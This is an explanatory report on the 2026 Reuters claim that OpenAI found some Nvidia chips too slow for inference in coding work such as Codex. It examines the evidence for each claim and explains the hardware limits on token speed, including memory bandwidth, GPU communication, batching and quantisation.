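# OpenAI's dissatisfaction with the speed of Nvidia chips for coding and other inference work

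## What do inference and chip speed mean, and who are the companies?

On 2 February 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI is unsatisfied with some Nvidia chips and looking for alternatives* that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was unhappy with the speed of some Nvidia chips for inference, which means running a finished AI model to produce answers. The complaint concerned certain kinds of work, including software development. Reuters also reported that OpenAI had been looking for alternatives since the previous year and had talked with two smaller chip companies, Cerebras and Groq. The article relied on unnamed sources.

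A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, uses a huge set of numbers, called weights or parameters, to predict what comes next in a stretch of text. Training sets those numbers. Cerebras, in the glossary of the prospectus for its May 2026 share offering, describes training as feeding a model large amounts of data and adjusting its parameters to reduce its errors. During inference, the numbers stay fixed and the model applies them to whatever a user sends. A developer trains a given model roughly once, then runs inference every time someone uses it.

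Training and inference make different demands on a computer. Training takes weeks, and no user is waiting for the result. Inference has to produce a response in seconds or less, except in bulk jobs that nobody is waiting for (Ma and Patterson, 2026, *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*). Ma and Patterson, who both work at Google, which makes its own AI chips, add that chipmakers have usually made inference chips by scaling down training chips. They write that, as of January 2026, no mainstream data-centre processor from Nvidia or Google had been designed solely for language-model inference.

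### One request, from prompt to answer

When a programmer pastes a file into a chat window and asks why it crashes, software first cuts the text into tokens, the units in which the model reads and writes. A token may be a word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb for English of about four characters per token, or 75 words per 100 tokens. The count varies with the language and the model.

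The model then works in two stages. The first is prefill, in which it processes all the tokens of the prompt in parallel and stores intermediate results for each in the key-value cache, or KV cache. The second is decode, in which it ordinarily writes its answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the prompt and everything the model has written so far.

Because of that difference in order, prefill and decode place different demands on the hardware. Prefill requires a lot of arithmetic at once. *Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space* (2026) describes decode as often "memory bound", meaning that its speed is limited more by reading the model's weights and the KV cache from memory at each step than by arithmetic. If one machine handles both stages, a long prompt from one user may also delay the answers that other users are already receiving. Ma and Patterson note that operators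 often run prefill and decode on different servers, which also lets them choose different chips for each.

The programmer notices none of this except as waiting, and the general word for the wait is latency. It comes in two parts. Time to first token is the delay before anything appears. It covers more than the chip's work: IETF's *LLM Benchmarking Terminology* (2026), a draft glossary for people who measure these systems, counts network transmission, authentication and time in the queue as well as prefill. When the service is quiet and the prompt short, prefill makes up most of the delay, but on a busy service the queue may. After that comes the time per output token, the average gap between one token and the next. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, gives its customers a formula that puts the two together:

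total response time = time to first token + (time per token × number of tokens generated)

Output speed is the inverse of the time per token, so 10 milliseconds per token equals 100 tokens per second. Artificial Analysis' *LLM Performance Leaderboard*, a widely used independent comparison of AI services, defines output speed as the tokens per second that a user receives while the model is generating. Measurement starts when the first piece of the answer arrives, so the figure excludes any time the user spends waiting in a queue before then.

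The table shows an answer of 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words, at two speeds. The half-second delay and the 4,000 reasoning tokens in the lower rows are invented for illustration.

| | At 50 tokens per second | At 1,000 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Time per token | 20 milliseconds | 1 millisecond |
| Decode of a 1,000-token answer | 20 seconds | 1 second |
| The same, with half a second before the first token | 20.5 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
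| The same again, with 4,000 reasoning tokens before the answer | 100.5 seconds | 5.5 seconds |

With the half-second delay, a twentyfold gain in output speed therefore makes the whole response a little under fourteen times faster for the user, because faster decoding doesn't shorten the queue or network delay. That fixed delay matters less as the output gets longer.

The last row needs explaining because many current models "reason" before they answer, writing out intermediate steps that the user may never see. OpenAI counts and bills these reasoning tokens as output, and it warns that a short visible answer can use many more tokens than its length suggests. Reasoning tokens also take time to generate, like any others. In the example, the programmer at the slower speed would look at an empty or half-empty screen for about 80 seconds before the answer began. Artificial Analysis' *Language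 Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* has a separate measure for this wait, the time to first *answer* token, because a service that displays its reasoning can produce a first token quickly and still keep users waiting for the answer.

Fifty tokens per second is about 37 words per second, much faster than anyone reads, so the slower machine may be adequate for a casual question. The extra speed starts to matter when the output isn't meant to be read word by word, as with hidden reasoning or long stretches of code.

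Output speed is how fast one user receives tokens, while throughput is how many tokens per second the machine produces for all users. The two can move in opposite directions. Reading a model's weights from memory for every token is slow, so operators usually process many requests in the same pass, which lets them share each read. *SiFAR* (2026) describes this practice, called batching, as increasing total output but making each user wait longer. *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (2026) calculates decode throughput as the number of output tokens per request, times the number of requests in the batch, divided by the decode time. For example, a machine that gives a single user 100 tokens per second has a throughput of 100. If the operator batches 64 users and each one's speed drops to 50, throughput rises to 3,200, or 32 times as much.

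These numbers are also invented, but people often confuse the two measures because both are given in tokens per second. A chip that does very well on one may be ordinary on the other. OpenAI's reported complaint was about how fast answers reached users.

### Processors and their memory

Nvidia's main product is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. Engineers first developed GPUs to draw images on screens, which requires many similar calculations that can be done at the same time. Neural networks need the same sort of arithmetic, so GPUs became the standard hardware for training them and then running them.

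A processor can only calculate with data that has reached it, and most of a large model's weights have to be stored elsewhere until they are needed. Modern data-centre GPUs store them in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is ordinary computer memory (DRAM) with the chips stacked on top of one another. Manufacturers mount several stacks right beside the processor, with a very wide connection between them. HBM is much faster than the memory in a desktop computer, and more expensive. But it is still a separate component, which is why Reuters wrote of GPUs relying on "external memory", and every byte has to cross from one piece of silicon to the other.

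Static random-access memory, or SRAM, is built into the processor's own silicon, so data in it has hardly any distance to travel. According to the Cerebras glossary, SRAM is faster than DRAM and uses less power while active, but it costs more and takes up more space for the same amount of data. Nearly all processors, including GPUs, contain a little SRAM for the data they need most often. Cerebras and Groq made it the main working memory of their chips. This should help with decode, since much of decode consists of fetching data from memory. The drawback is limited capacity, which Ma and Patterson consider a serious problem because language models soon outgrew what the two companies could fit on a chip.

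### The four companies

OpenAI develops the models behind ChatGPT and sells access to them. It had 1.2 billion users in total by late September 2026, according to *DevDay 2026 の振り返り* (2026), the Japanese edition of its review of that year's developer conference. When Reuters published its article, an OpenAI spokesperson said that Nvidia powered the vast majority of its inference fleet.

The OpenAI product that matters most here is Codex, a coding agent. Unlike a chatbot, which replies to a message and stops, a coding agent works through a task in steps. To fix a bug, for example, it reads the files, edits them, runs the program's tests, looks at what failed and tries again. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of how people use Codex, dates its first release to April 2025. That version was a tool for the programmer's own command line. A version that runs in OpenAI's data centres followed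 on 16 May, and OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) put the typical task at between one and 30 minutes. Some of that time goes to running tests and other commands, which a faster AI chip would not shorten. But the agent calls the model many times during a task, and the waits for each prefill and decode add up.

Codex had more than 5 million weekly users by June 2026, over six times as many as when its desktop app came out in February, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). About a fifth of them were office workers other than software developers, who used it for tasks such as writing reports and making spreadsheets.

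Nvidia is the leading supplier of AI chips. Reuters said it dominated training but faced more competition in inference. Nvidia was both a supplier to OpenAI and a prospective investor in it. In September 2025 it announced that it intended to invest as much as $100 billion in OpenAI, and the two companies were still negotiating when the Reuters article appeared.

Cerebras makes the largest commercial chip in the world. Chipmakers normally print many copies of a design on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and cut it up. Cerebras uses the whole wafer for a single processor, which by its own figures has 58 times the area of one of the two chips in Nvidia's B200 package. The company delivered its first systems in 2020, had revenue of $510 million in 2025 and sold shares to the public in May 2026. Its prospectus is a good source for definitions and the company's accounts, but Cerebras has a commercial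 interest in what it says there about the benefits of speed. Its headline claim of answers "up to 15 times faster" than leading GPU systems is a best case on openly available models.

Groq was founded in 2016 to build chips for inference, which it calls language processing units, or LPUs. In December 2025 it licensed its technology to Nvidia. Groq described the licence as non-exclusive, so others could in principle buy one too, but its founder, Jonathan Ross, its president, Sunny Madra, and other staff moved to Nvidia as part of the agreement. Groq continued to operate, including its cloud service, under a new chief executive, Simon Edwards. Groq had already made its deal with Nvidia, and Cerebras had already signed with OpenAI, when the public learned that OpenAI had talked with both companies.

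### Why capacity comes in megawatts

OpenAI (2026) announced on 14 January that it would buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity from Cerebras, to arrive in stages through 2028. OpenAI did not give the size of the purchase in chips or tokens per second.

A megawatt is a million watts, a measure of how quickly equipment uses electricity. It is now also used to measure computing capacity because electricity so often runs short. Ma and Patterson list power before floor space and carbon budgets among the limits on what a data centre can hold. Memory alone uses a fair amount. At their ballpark figure of 40 watts for a stack of the newest HBM, the eight stacks on one of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs would draw about 320 watts, and a large site has many thousands of processors, plus their cooling. An operator with a fixed supply of power has to choose which machines to run. Megawatts also let a buyer add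 up orders from different makers, whose chips may be as different as a GPU and an entire wafer, and sign for deliveries years ahead, even if the exact chip model doesn't exist yet.

A megawatt figure doesn't measure how much work a data center does. Two data centers with the same power supply can differ widely in throughput, and even more in the speed each user gets, depending on their chips and how heavily the operator batches requests. One of Reuters' sources said that OpenAI wanted new hardware for about 10% of its inference computing, but hardware that uses a tenth of the power may not produce a tenth of the tokens.

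## What did Reuters report, and how firm is each claim?

Eight sources told Reuters that OpenAI was unsatisfied with some of Nvidia's latest AI chips and had been looking for alternatives since 2025. Reuters stated how many sources it had for most of its claims, and the more specific claims had far fewer. The 10% figure came from a single unnamed person.

| Claim | Unnamed sources |
|---|---|
| OpenAI is unsatisfied with some of Nvidia's latest chips and has sought alternatives since 2025 | Eight |
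| Nvidia's hardware answers too slowly for some problems, such as software development and AI communicating with other software | Seven |
| OpenAI discussed chips for faster inference with companies including Cerebras and Groq | Two |
| New hardware should eventually cover about 10% of OpenAI's inference needs | One |
| Nvidia's licensing deal with Groq ended Groq's talks with OpenAI | One |
| The problem was particularly visible in Codex | One |
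| OpenAI staff blamed GPU-based hardware for some of Codex's weakness | One |
| OpenAI's changing product plans slowed its investment talks with Nvidia | One |
| Nvidia approached Cerebras and Groq about buying them | More than one, number not given |

Reuters did not say where any of these people worked. They could have been at OpenAI, Nvidia, one of the smaller chip companies or an investor. The seven were presumably among the eight. The eight also may not have reached their views independently. If one team at OpenAI decided in 2025 that GPUs were too slow for coding and told its colleagues, many people could later have repeated that conclusion in good faith. Even so, eight people are unlikely to have described a complaint that nobody at OpenAI had made, though their number is much weaker evidence of how serious the complaint was.

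Reuters also doesn't name a chip model, give a speed in tokens per second or state a target that Nvidia's hardware missed, so an outsider can't check the claim. The phrase "AI communicating with other software" is vague too, though it probably refers to agents that call other programs, where a machine rather than a person waits for the output.

OpenAI had announced its Cerebras contract on 14 January, before the Reuters report, so only the Groq part of the claim about talks still depends on unnamed people. Groq declined to comment. OpenAI had once considered buying Cerebras, according to *OpenAI signs deal, worth $10B, for compute from Cerebras*, a news report from January 2026.

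The Cerebras contract is better evidence of a complaint about speed than OpenAI's other purchases. OpenAI had also made a deal with AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, but AMD's chips rely on external memory just as Nvidia's do. A customer may also want a second supplier to get more chips or a better price. The Cerebras deal was explicitly for speed, and in the January announcement Sachin Katti of OpenAI called the new capacity "a dedicated low-latency inference solution".

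The claims about Codex are weaker. Each comes from one source, perhaps the same person. One claim is that the problem had become particularly visible in Codex, and the other is that staff attributed some of Codex's weakness to GPU-based hardware. Reuters did not say what the weakness was, or whether staff had tested their explanation by running the same model on other hardware.

Other outlets soon repeated the 10% figure, but that didn't add a second source. Wccftech's *The NVIDIA-OpenAI Fiasco Isn’t About Compute, It’s About Control*, for example, takes the figure from Reuters.

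### The $100 billion plan

Nvidia and OpenAI were negotiating a much larger deal when the article came out. On 22 September 2025, they had announced a letter of intent, which sets out plans ahead of a final contract (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI would install at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, amounting to millions of GPUs. Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, or about $10 billion as each gigawatt came into use, which tied OpenAI's funding to its choice of hardware. The companies planned to bring the first gigawatt online in the second half of 2026 and expected to settle the details "in the coming weeks".

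The talks took far longer, and in early December Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, acknowledged that the deal was still unsigned, according to Fortune's *Nvidia CFO admits the $100 billion OpenAI megadeal ‘still’ isn’t* (2025). On Friday 30 January 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the talks had stalled because some people inside Nvidia had doubts. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Halts Plan to Invest $100 Billion in OpenAI, WSJ Says* (2026) describes the negotiations as having "broken down". The *Journal*, which also relied on unnamed people, said that Jensen Huang had privately stressed that the agreement wasn't binding, and that he had criticised a lack of discipline in OpenAI's business and worried about the competition OpenAI faced from Google and Anthropic.

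Huang was Nvidia's chief executive at the time. Nvidia announced on 12 November 2026 that he had resigned from that post and from the board, and Kress became interim chief executive.

Huang responded to the *Journal* in Taipei over the weekend. On Saturday he called it "nonsense" to say he was unhappy with OpenAI, according to *Nvidia CEO Huang denies he is unhappy with OpenAI* (Blanchard, 2026). He promised a "huge" investment, probably Nvidia's largest ever, but when a reporter asked whether it would exceed $100 billion, he replied, "No, no, nothing like that". On Sunday he said of the $100 billion, "It was never a commitment", according to *Pledge to invest $100 billion in OpenAI was ‘never a commitment’* (Wu and Lichtenberg, 2026). He also said that the timing of the first gigawatt was up to OpenAI. Reuters published its article about the chips on Monday.

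Reuters attributed the delay to OpenAI, whereas the *Journal* attributed it to hesitation at Nvidia. Reuters's one source said that OpenAI's product plans had changed the kind of computing it needed, and that this had bogged down the talks with Nvidia. Both explanations could be true, since OpenAI may have wanted different hardware while some people at Nvidia were losing interest in the investment. But Huang disputed the *Journal*'s account, and the Reuters account rests on a single source.

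Nvidia and OpenAI still kept working together. Nvidia joined a $110 billion funding round soon afterwards, according to Wccftech's *OpenAI Is Set to Be the Biggest Customer* (2026). In August, Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia was guaranteeing up to $105 billion for a data centre campus that OpenAI planned in Ohio.

### On the record

Altman had talked publicly about speed before the Reuters article appeared. At a town hall in January, he said OpenAI was aiming for major gains in speed as well as much lower prices, according to IT Brief UK. In remarks carried by Longport, an investor news service, he said some customers would pay far more to get a result in a hundredth of the time. On a call with reporters on 30 January, he said customers using OpenAI's coding models would "put a big premium on speed for coding work". He named the Cerebras deal as one way to meet that demand and said speed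 mattered less to casual ChatGPT users.

Altman confirmed on the record that OpenAI wanted more speed for coding and had gone to another chipmaker to get it, which covers much of what the seven sources said. He didn't criticise Nvidia in these remarks, which leave open whether OpenAI was dissatisfied with Nvidia's chips or simply saw a chance to sell something faster.

Huang's "nonsense" remark, which Reuters quoted in the article, doesn't contradict the report. He made it two days earlier, about whether he was unhappy with OpenAI. He could have answered the chip story on Tuesday 3 February, when Jim Cramer interviewed him on CNBC (2026). Cramer asked whether there was any controversy over the investment, and Huang called the idea "complete nonsense". When Cramer pressed him about the September agreement, Huang said "The first deal is on", then talked about OpenAI's current funding round,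 a separate matter. Neither man brought up the speed of Nvidia's chips. Cramer did mention "eight different sources saying this one can't happen", apparently confusing Reuters' eight sources on chips with the stories about the investment.

Nvidia came closer to contradicting the seven sources in its written statement to Reuters. It credited its popularity for inference to "the best performance and total cost of ownership at scale". If "performance" means how fast each user gets an answer, Nvidia was disputing their account. But the reference to cost and scale suggests it meant something nearer to throughput.

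OpenAI's spokesperson was more careful, saying that Nvidia delivers the best performance *per dollar* for inference and powers the vast majority of OpenAI's inference fleet. Both claims are compatible with the report. Chips can offer the best performance per dollar and still be too slow for one kind of work, and 90% of the fleet would be a vast majority.

Altman replied more sharply on X after the article came out. Gallagher (2026), in *OpenAI’s Altman Says Nvidia Makes the Best AI Chips in the World*, quotes him as saying "We love working with NVIDIA", that OpenAI hoped to be "a gigantic customer for a very long time", and "I don’t get where all this insanity is coming from." The post reads like a denial, and some of the trade press took it as one, as in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Denies Report of Dissatisfaction With Nvidia AI Chips*. But Altman didn't mention speed or coding, and after a weekend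 of stories about the investment, he didn't say which story he meant. Calling Nvidia's chips the best in the world is hard to reconcile with broad dissatisfaction, but Reuters had reported dissatisfaction only with some chips for some tasks.

Reuters later updated the article to include the post but kept the article's original claims and source counts. It repeated the finding the next day in *Nvidia will consider investing in OpenAI IPO, CEO Huang tells CNBC* (2026).

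### Possible motives

People at OpenAI had reasons to talk to Reuters besides frustration with slow chips. The investment talks were unfinished, and a buyer usually gets better terms if the seller knows it has alternatives. Wccftech interpreted the dispute as a contest over who would get the better deal on computing. OpenAI was also trying to raise up to $100 billion from investors, and the *Journal* had just suggested that Nvidia was having second thoughts. A story about OpenAI doubting Nvidia would have suited OpenAI better than one about Nvidia doubting OpenAI. The timing makes this motive look plausible, though a report with eight sources probably took longer than a weekend to prepare.

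Competition in coding tools may have given staff another motive to blame the hardware for Codex's weaknesses, rather than their own model or software. *OpenAI takes aim at Anthropic's coding mojo*, from the journalist Alex Heath's newsletter Sources, describes a press briefing for the Codex desktop app, probably the same call on which Altman talked about speed. One reporter said that Claude Code, Anthropic's rival product, was having its "ChatGPT moment", and OpenAI's executives responded that Codex was better at difficult work. Staff could still be right about the hardware. Reuters wrote, without citing a source, that Claude and Google's Gemini benefited from relying more heavily on Google's in-house chips.

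Cerebras also stood to gain from news that OpenAI found Nvidia's chips too slow. In January it was in talks to raise another $1 billion at a $22 billion valuation, and it had postponed its share offering several times, according to *OpenAI signs deal, worth $10B, for compute from Cerebras*. Cerebras declined to comment for the Reuters article, but people close to it could still have been among the sources. The same January report notes that Altman was an investor in Cerebras, so when he told reporters about the demand for fast chips, he had a personal interest in that demand as well as OpenAI's interest in selling Codex.

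It is harder to see why someone at Nvidia would spread the complaint about speed, since the story was bad news about their product for most people there. An employee who opposed the investment might have done so, or one who wanted to attribute the delay to OpenAI's changing plans.

Both companies also had reasons to praise their relationship publicly. OpenAI needed Nvidia's chips and wanted its money, and Nvidia wanted to keep a huge customer and protect its reputation in inference. They would have praised the relationship whether or not the report was accurate, so their praise is weak evidence against it. Altman's remarks on 30 January are more useful because he made them before the report was published.

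### OpenAI's announcement ten days later

On 12 February, OpenAI launched a small, fast coding model that runs on Cerebras hardware. In the announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026), OpenAI wrote, "As models become more capable, interaction speed becomes a clear bottleneck," and described Cerebras as excelling at work that needs extremely low latency. This supports the seven sources on the main point, that OpenAI considered speed a problem for coding and wanted non-GPU hardware to fix it. But the announcement also advertises a fast product, so some emphasis on speed was to be expected.

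OpenAI wrote in the same announcement that GPUs "remain foundational" to its training and inference and produce the most cost-effective tokens for broad use, and that Cerebras "complements that foundation". This is close to what the spokesperson had told Reuters about performance per dollar, and it suggests that OpenAI was not turning away from Nvidia. Reuters never claimed that it was, although the phrases "shift in strategy" and "significant test of Nvidia's AI dominance" in its report may have led some readers to expect a bigger break.

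The announcement gives less support to the claim that GPUs were to blame for Codex's weakness. While training the new model, OpenAI realised that the model's speed accounted for only part of the wait. There were also delays in sending data between the user's computer and OpenAI's servers, and in the software that handled each request. OpenAI rewrote parts of that software and began keeping one connection open throughout a session. It says these changes cut the overhead on each round trip by 80%, the overhead on each token by 30% and the time to first token by half. The overhead percentages cover only the time added around the model's work, so the total wait fell by less. OpenAI planned to extend the changes to all its models, including those on GPUs, so some of the delay that Codex users noticed in January was not caused by Nvidia's chips.

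A model can also finish sooner by writing less. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* says that this larger model, released a few days after the Reuters article, reached its benchmark results with fewer tokens than any earlier model. OpenAI hasn't published how much of Codex's earlier delay came from the chips, the surrounding software or the length of the model's output. The staff who blamed GPUs for "some" of the weakness may well have been right, but without those figures we can't tell whether "some" was most of it or a small part.

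## What limits how fast a GPU can write an answer?

To write one token, a language model passes a list of numbers through a stack of layers, and each layer multiplies the list by its own weights. A "dense" model uses every weight for every token. The GPU fetches each layer's weights from HBM into its small SRAM, where the next layer's weights then replace them. So for the next token, it has to fetch all the weights again and also read the user's KV cache.

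That sets a minimum time per token. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, writes it as the size of the weights plus the KV cache, divided by the memory bandwidth, which is the number of bytes the memory can deliver per second. Turned upside down, it gives a maximum speed:

output speed ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Nvidia's specification for the DGX B200, a server with eight Blackwell GPUs, lists 64 terabytes per second of HBM bandwidth, or 8 terabytes per second for each GPU. Suppose a model has 100 billion active parameters (the ones it uses for each token), each stored in one byte. One GPU then has to read 100 gigabytes per token, which takes 12.5 milliseconds, so it can write at most 80 tokens per second. Reading the KV cache lowers that limit a little.

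The arithmetic takes almost no time by comparison. Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition, for a total of 200 billion operations per token. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200* gives the chip's speed as 4,500 trillion operations per second on one-byte numbers, so the calculation could take about 0.04 milliseconds. The GPU's calculating units would be waiting for data more than 99% of the time. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of the limits of decode by researchers at Nvidia, also estimates that the main calculating units are busy 1% of the time or less when a machine serves few users. The imbalance has been growing for years. Ma and Patterson note that the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs (on 64-bit numbers) rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold.

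The size of the KV cache depends on the model's design. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compares three open models at two bytes per stored number. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needs 516 kilobytes per token, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B needs 328, and DeepSeek-V3, which stores a compressed version, needs 70. If a coding agent has read 100,000 tokens of files and test results, the cache takes up about 52 gigabytes with Llama and 7 with DeepSeek-V3. Adding 52 gigabytes to the example would cut the limit from 80 tokens per second to 53.

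GPUs don't reach the bound in practice, and those with the fastest memory can miss it by the most. Chen ran three small models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for one user on four Nvidia GPUs. With one of the models and a short context, the L4, a cheap GPU with slow memory, reached about 81% of its bound. The H100, with eleven times the bandwidth, reached only 27%. Chen attributes the gap to the delay in launching kernels, the many small programs that a GPU runs for each token. That delay is about the same however fast the memory is, so it takes up a larger share of the time on a fast GPU. To test this, Chen used a feature that records the whole sequence of kernels and launches it at once. The H100 became 26% faster and the L4 only 3%, which supports the explanation. But the H100 would still reach only roughly 34% of its bound, so launch delays can't explain the whole gap. Chen also used fairly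 ordinary software, and a company like OpenAI can probably do better.

### Splitting the model across eight GPUs

Eight GPUs can each hold an eighth of every layer and read their parts at the same time, which is called tensor parallelism. In the example, each GPU would read 12.5 gigabytes per token in 1.56 milliseconds, raising the limit from 80 to 640 tokens per second.

But each GPU now has only a partial result for each layer. The GPUs have to add these together and share the total before any of them can continue, in an operation called an all-reduce. This happens twice per layer for every token, so a model with 100 layers needs 200 exchanges per token. *SiFAR*, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Nvidia, timed one exchange among eight H200s, an older GPU, at 5.1 microseconds. At that rate, communication would add about 1 millisecond to the 1.56 milliseconds spent reading. The limit would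 fall to about 390 tokens per second, making eight GPUs a little under five times as fast as one.

Each message is only about 8 kilobytes, so a connection with more bandwidth would hardly help. Of the 5.1 microseconds, the GPUs spent 3.15 confirming to one another that each had its data ready and had received the result. More generally, Ma and Patterson write that engineers designed the networks between AI chips for training, which sends large amounts of data at once, whereas decode constantly sends small messages and depends more on how quickly each one arrives.

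Mirzaei and Mitra (2026), in *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference*, put communication at 30% to 40% of decode time in their tests at Dell. They model the communication time for each layer as

k × (P − 1) × [α + M ÷ (P × β)]

where k is the number of exchanges, P the number of GPUs, α the fixed delay, M the size of the message and β the bandwidth of the link. The time for calculation falls as P rises, but the total fixed delay grows with each GPU added, so beyond some number of GPUs the model gets slower. The formula may be too pessimistic for Nvidia's newer servers, whose switches can do some of the adding. *SiFAR* measured 4.4 microseconds with four GPUs and 5.1 with eight, a much smaller increase than the formula would give if the fixed delay dominated.

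*SiFAR* also reports that Llama 3.1 8B took 2.73 milliseconds per token on one H200 and 1.43 on eight. A perfect split would have taken 0.34. All-reduce accounted for 30% of the 1.43 milliseconds, so eliminating it would still have left about 1 millisecond. An 8-billion-parameter model is a hard case, though, because there is little reading to divide among the GPUs. The researchers then redesigned the exchange so that GPUs start fetching data without waiting for confirmation that it is ready, check afterwards, and repeat the exchange if it wasn't. This and two other changes cut the exchange to 2.4 microseconds. They made the Llama model 18.6% faster and a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model 13.1% faster.

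*LIMINAL* calculates how fast up to 128 chips could write an answer for one user, if each chip had 4 terabytes per second of bandwidth, half that of a B200. Its formula's predictions differed from measured speeds on existing machines by an average of 7.6%.

| Model | 8 chips | 32 chips | 128 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 486 tokens/s | about 1,200 | about 2,100 |
| Llama 3 405B | 86 tokens/s | 290 | 776 |

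Using sixteen times as many chips makes the larger model nine times as fast, but the smaller one only a little over four times as fast. *LIMINAL* also varies memory bandwidth alone. Doubling or quadrupling it helps a great deal, but further increases help less because the chips spend more of their time waiting for one another.

Operators can instead give each GPU a different group of layers, which is called pipeline parallelism. This needs much less communication between GPUs, but each token still has to pass through the groups in order, so the combined bandwidth doesn't make a single user's answer any faster.

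### Sharing each read among many users

Nobody would normally use eight GPUs, let alone 128, for just one person's answer. Batching lets many users share each read of the weights. In the example, the calculating units could do the arithmetic for about 280 users in the time one read takes.

However, each user has a separate KV cache that the GPU has to read, so a step takes longer as users are added and as their text gets longer. The table continues the example on eight B200s, using the KV-cache size of Qwen-2.5 72B. It assumes communication takes 1 millisecond per step, although that time would grow somewhat with the batch.

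| Users in the batch | Text per user | Read per step | Speed for each user | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 tokens | 103 GB | 383 tokens/s | 383 tokens/s |
| 32 | 10,000 tokens | 205 GB | 238 tokens/s | 7,600 tokens/s |
| 128 | 10,000 tokens | 519 GB | 110 tokens/s | 14,000 tokens/s |
| 1 | 100,000 tokens | 133 GB | 325 tokens/s | 325 tokens/s |
| 32 | 100,000 tokens | 1,149 GB | 53 tokens/s | 1,700 tokens/s |

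With short texts, going from one user to 32 cuts each user's speed by 38% and raises the server's total output 20-fold. With long texts, it cuts each user's speed by five-sixths and raises total output only fivefold. The 32 users' caches alone take up more than 1,000 of the server's 1,440 gigabytes, and 128 such users wouldn't fit. Coding agents tend to have this problem because they accumulate long contexts.

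*SiFAR* found that the time per token on eight H200s rose more than 3.5-fold when the batch size increased from 1 to 256. Nvidia reports that a B200 produces 10,000 tokens per second on Llama 3.3 70B when each user gets 50, which implies about 200 users per GPU. An operator could deliver faster answers on the same chips by running smaller batches, but this would lower throughput and so raise the cost per token. The speed that a ChatGPT or Codex user sees therefore depends partly on the chip and partly on how many other users OpenAI puts in the same batch, a number it doesn't publish.

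### Models that use only some of their weights

Many recent large models are mixtures of experts. Most of their layers contain many separate blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router chooses a few for each token. Zhao and colleagues describe DeepSeek-V3 as using 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token. At one byte per parameter, a GPU with 8 terabytes per second of bandwidth could read those active parameters 216 times per second, compared with 12 times for a dense model with 671 billion parameters. The worked example therefore counts only active parameters.

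The inactive experts still need to be in memory, because the model may use them for the next token. DeepSeek-V3 would take up 671 gigabytes, and a B200 has 180, so even a slow service needs at least four GPUs and some communication between them.

Batching also helps less in small batches. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts in each of these layers and chooses eight per token, plus one that every token uses. A single user therefore needs about 3% of the 256 at each step. If the router chose at random, 32 users would together need about 64%, so the GPUs would have to read most of the model. In larger batches, users begin to share experts, but the load can still be uneven. *LIMINAL* simulated 64 users and found that the busiest expert received about three times the average number of tokens, and the others had to wait for it. The paper judged the effect on DeepSeek-V3's overall speed to be small.

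The network can limit speed more than memory does. Zhao and colleagues calculate the communication time when each GPU holds one expert and processes 32 tokens at a time. Sending each token to its nine experts and collecting the results takes 121 microseconds per layer over a 400-gigabit InfiniBand network, a common way of linking servers. They run two half-batches in turn, so that one can calculate while the other communicates, which doubles the time to 242 microseconds. Over 61 layers, this adds up to 14.8 milliseconds per token, or 67 tokens per second, however fast the memory is.

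They repeat the calculation for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which connects 72 GPUs through links 18 times as fast, and get about 1,200 tokens per second. Both numbers are estimates that leave out the fixed delays that matter so much in the all-reduce tests. The second is probably more optimistic because its messages take only a few microseconds. But the comparison explains why a buyer who cares about speed would look at the connections between GPUs as well as the GPUs themselves.

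### What software can do

The simplest remedy is to lower the precision by storing each weight in fewer bits. Using four bits instead of eight shrinks the example model to 50 gigabytes and doubles the limit on one GPU to 160 tokens per second. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) says that going from 16 bits to four helps more than a hardware generation. That change raises the limit fourfold, while Nvidia took two generations, from the A100 to the B200, to raise bandwidth by about as much.

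On eight GPUs the gain is smaller, because smaller weights don't reduce the time the GPUs spend communicating. Halving the size of the weights in the example raises the speed by 44%, from about 390 to 560 tokens per second. The software also has to support the smaller format properly. On the L4, Chen tried three ways of running a model at four bits, which should have made it nearly four times as fast as at 16. One made it 5% faster, another 38% faster, and the third 3.6 times as fast. In *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026), going from 16 bits to four on a small desktop machine reduced the wait more than adding a second machine did.

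Rounding the weights can make a model less accurate. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports average losses, relative to 16-bit weights, of 0.6 percentage points for a model with 375 billion parameters and 1.1 points for one with 32 billion. It warns that its tests used short texts and don't establish accuracy on long ones, which a coding agent would need to process. An operator can only reduce the precision once or twice, because there are few bits left to remove below four.

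Speculative decoding gets more than one token out of each read. A small, fast "draft" model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, much as it would process a short prompt. The large model keeps the predictions up to the first mistake and replaces the mistake with its own token. If three predictions are right, the pass produces four tokens for about the same memory traffic as one. The output should be as good as without the draft model, because the large model accepts or generates every token.

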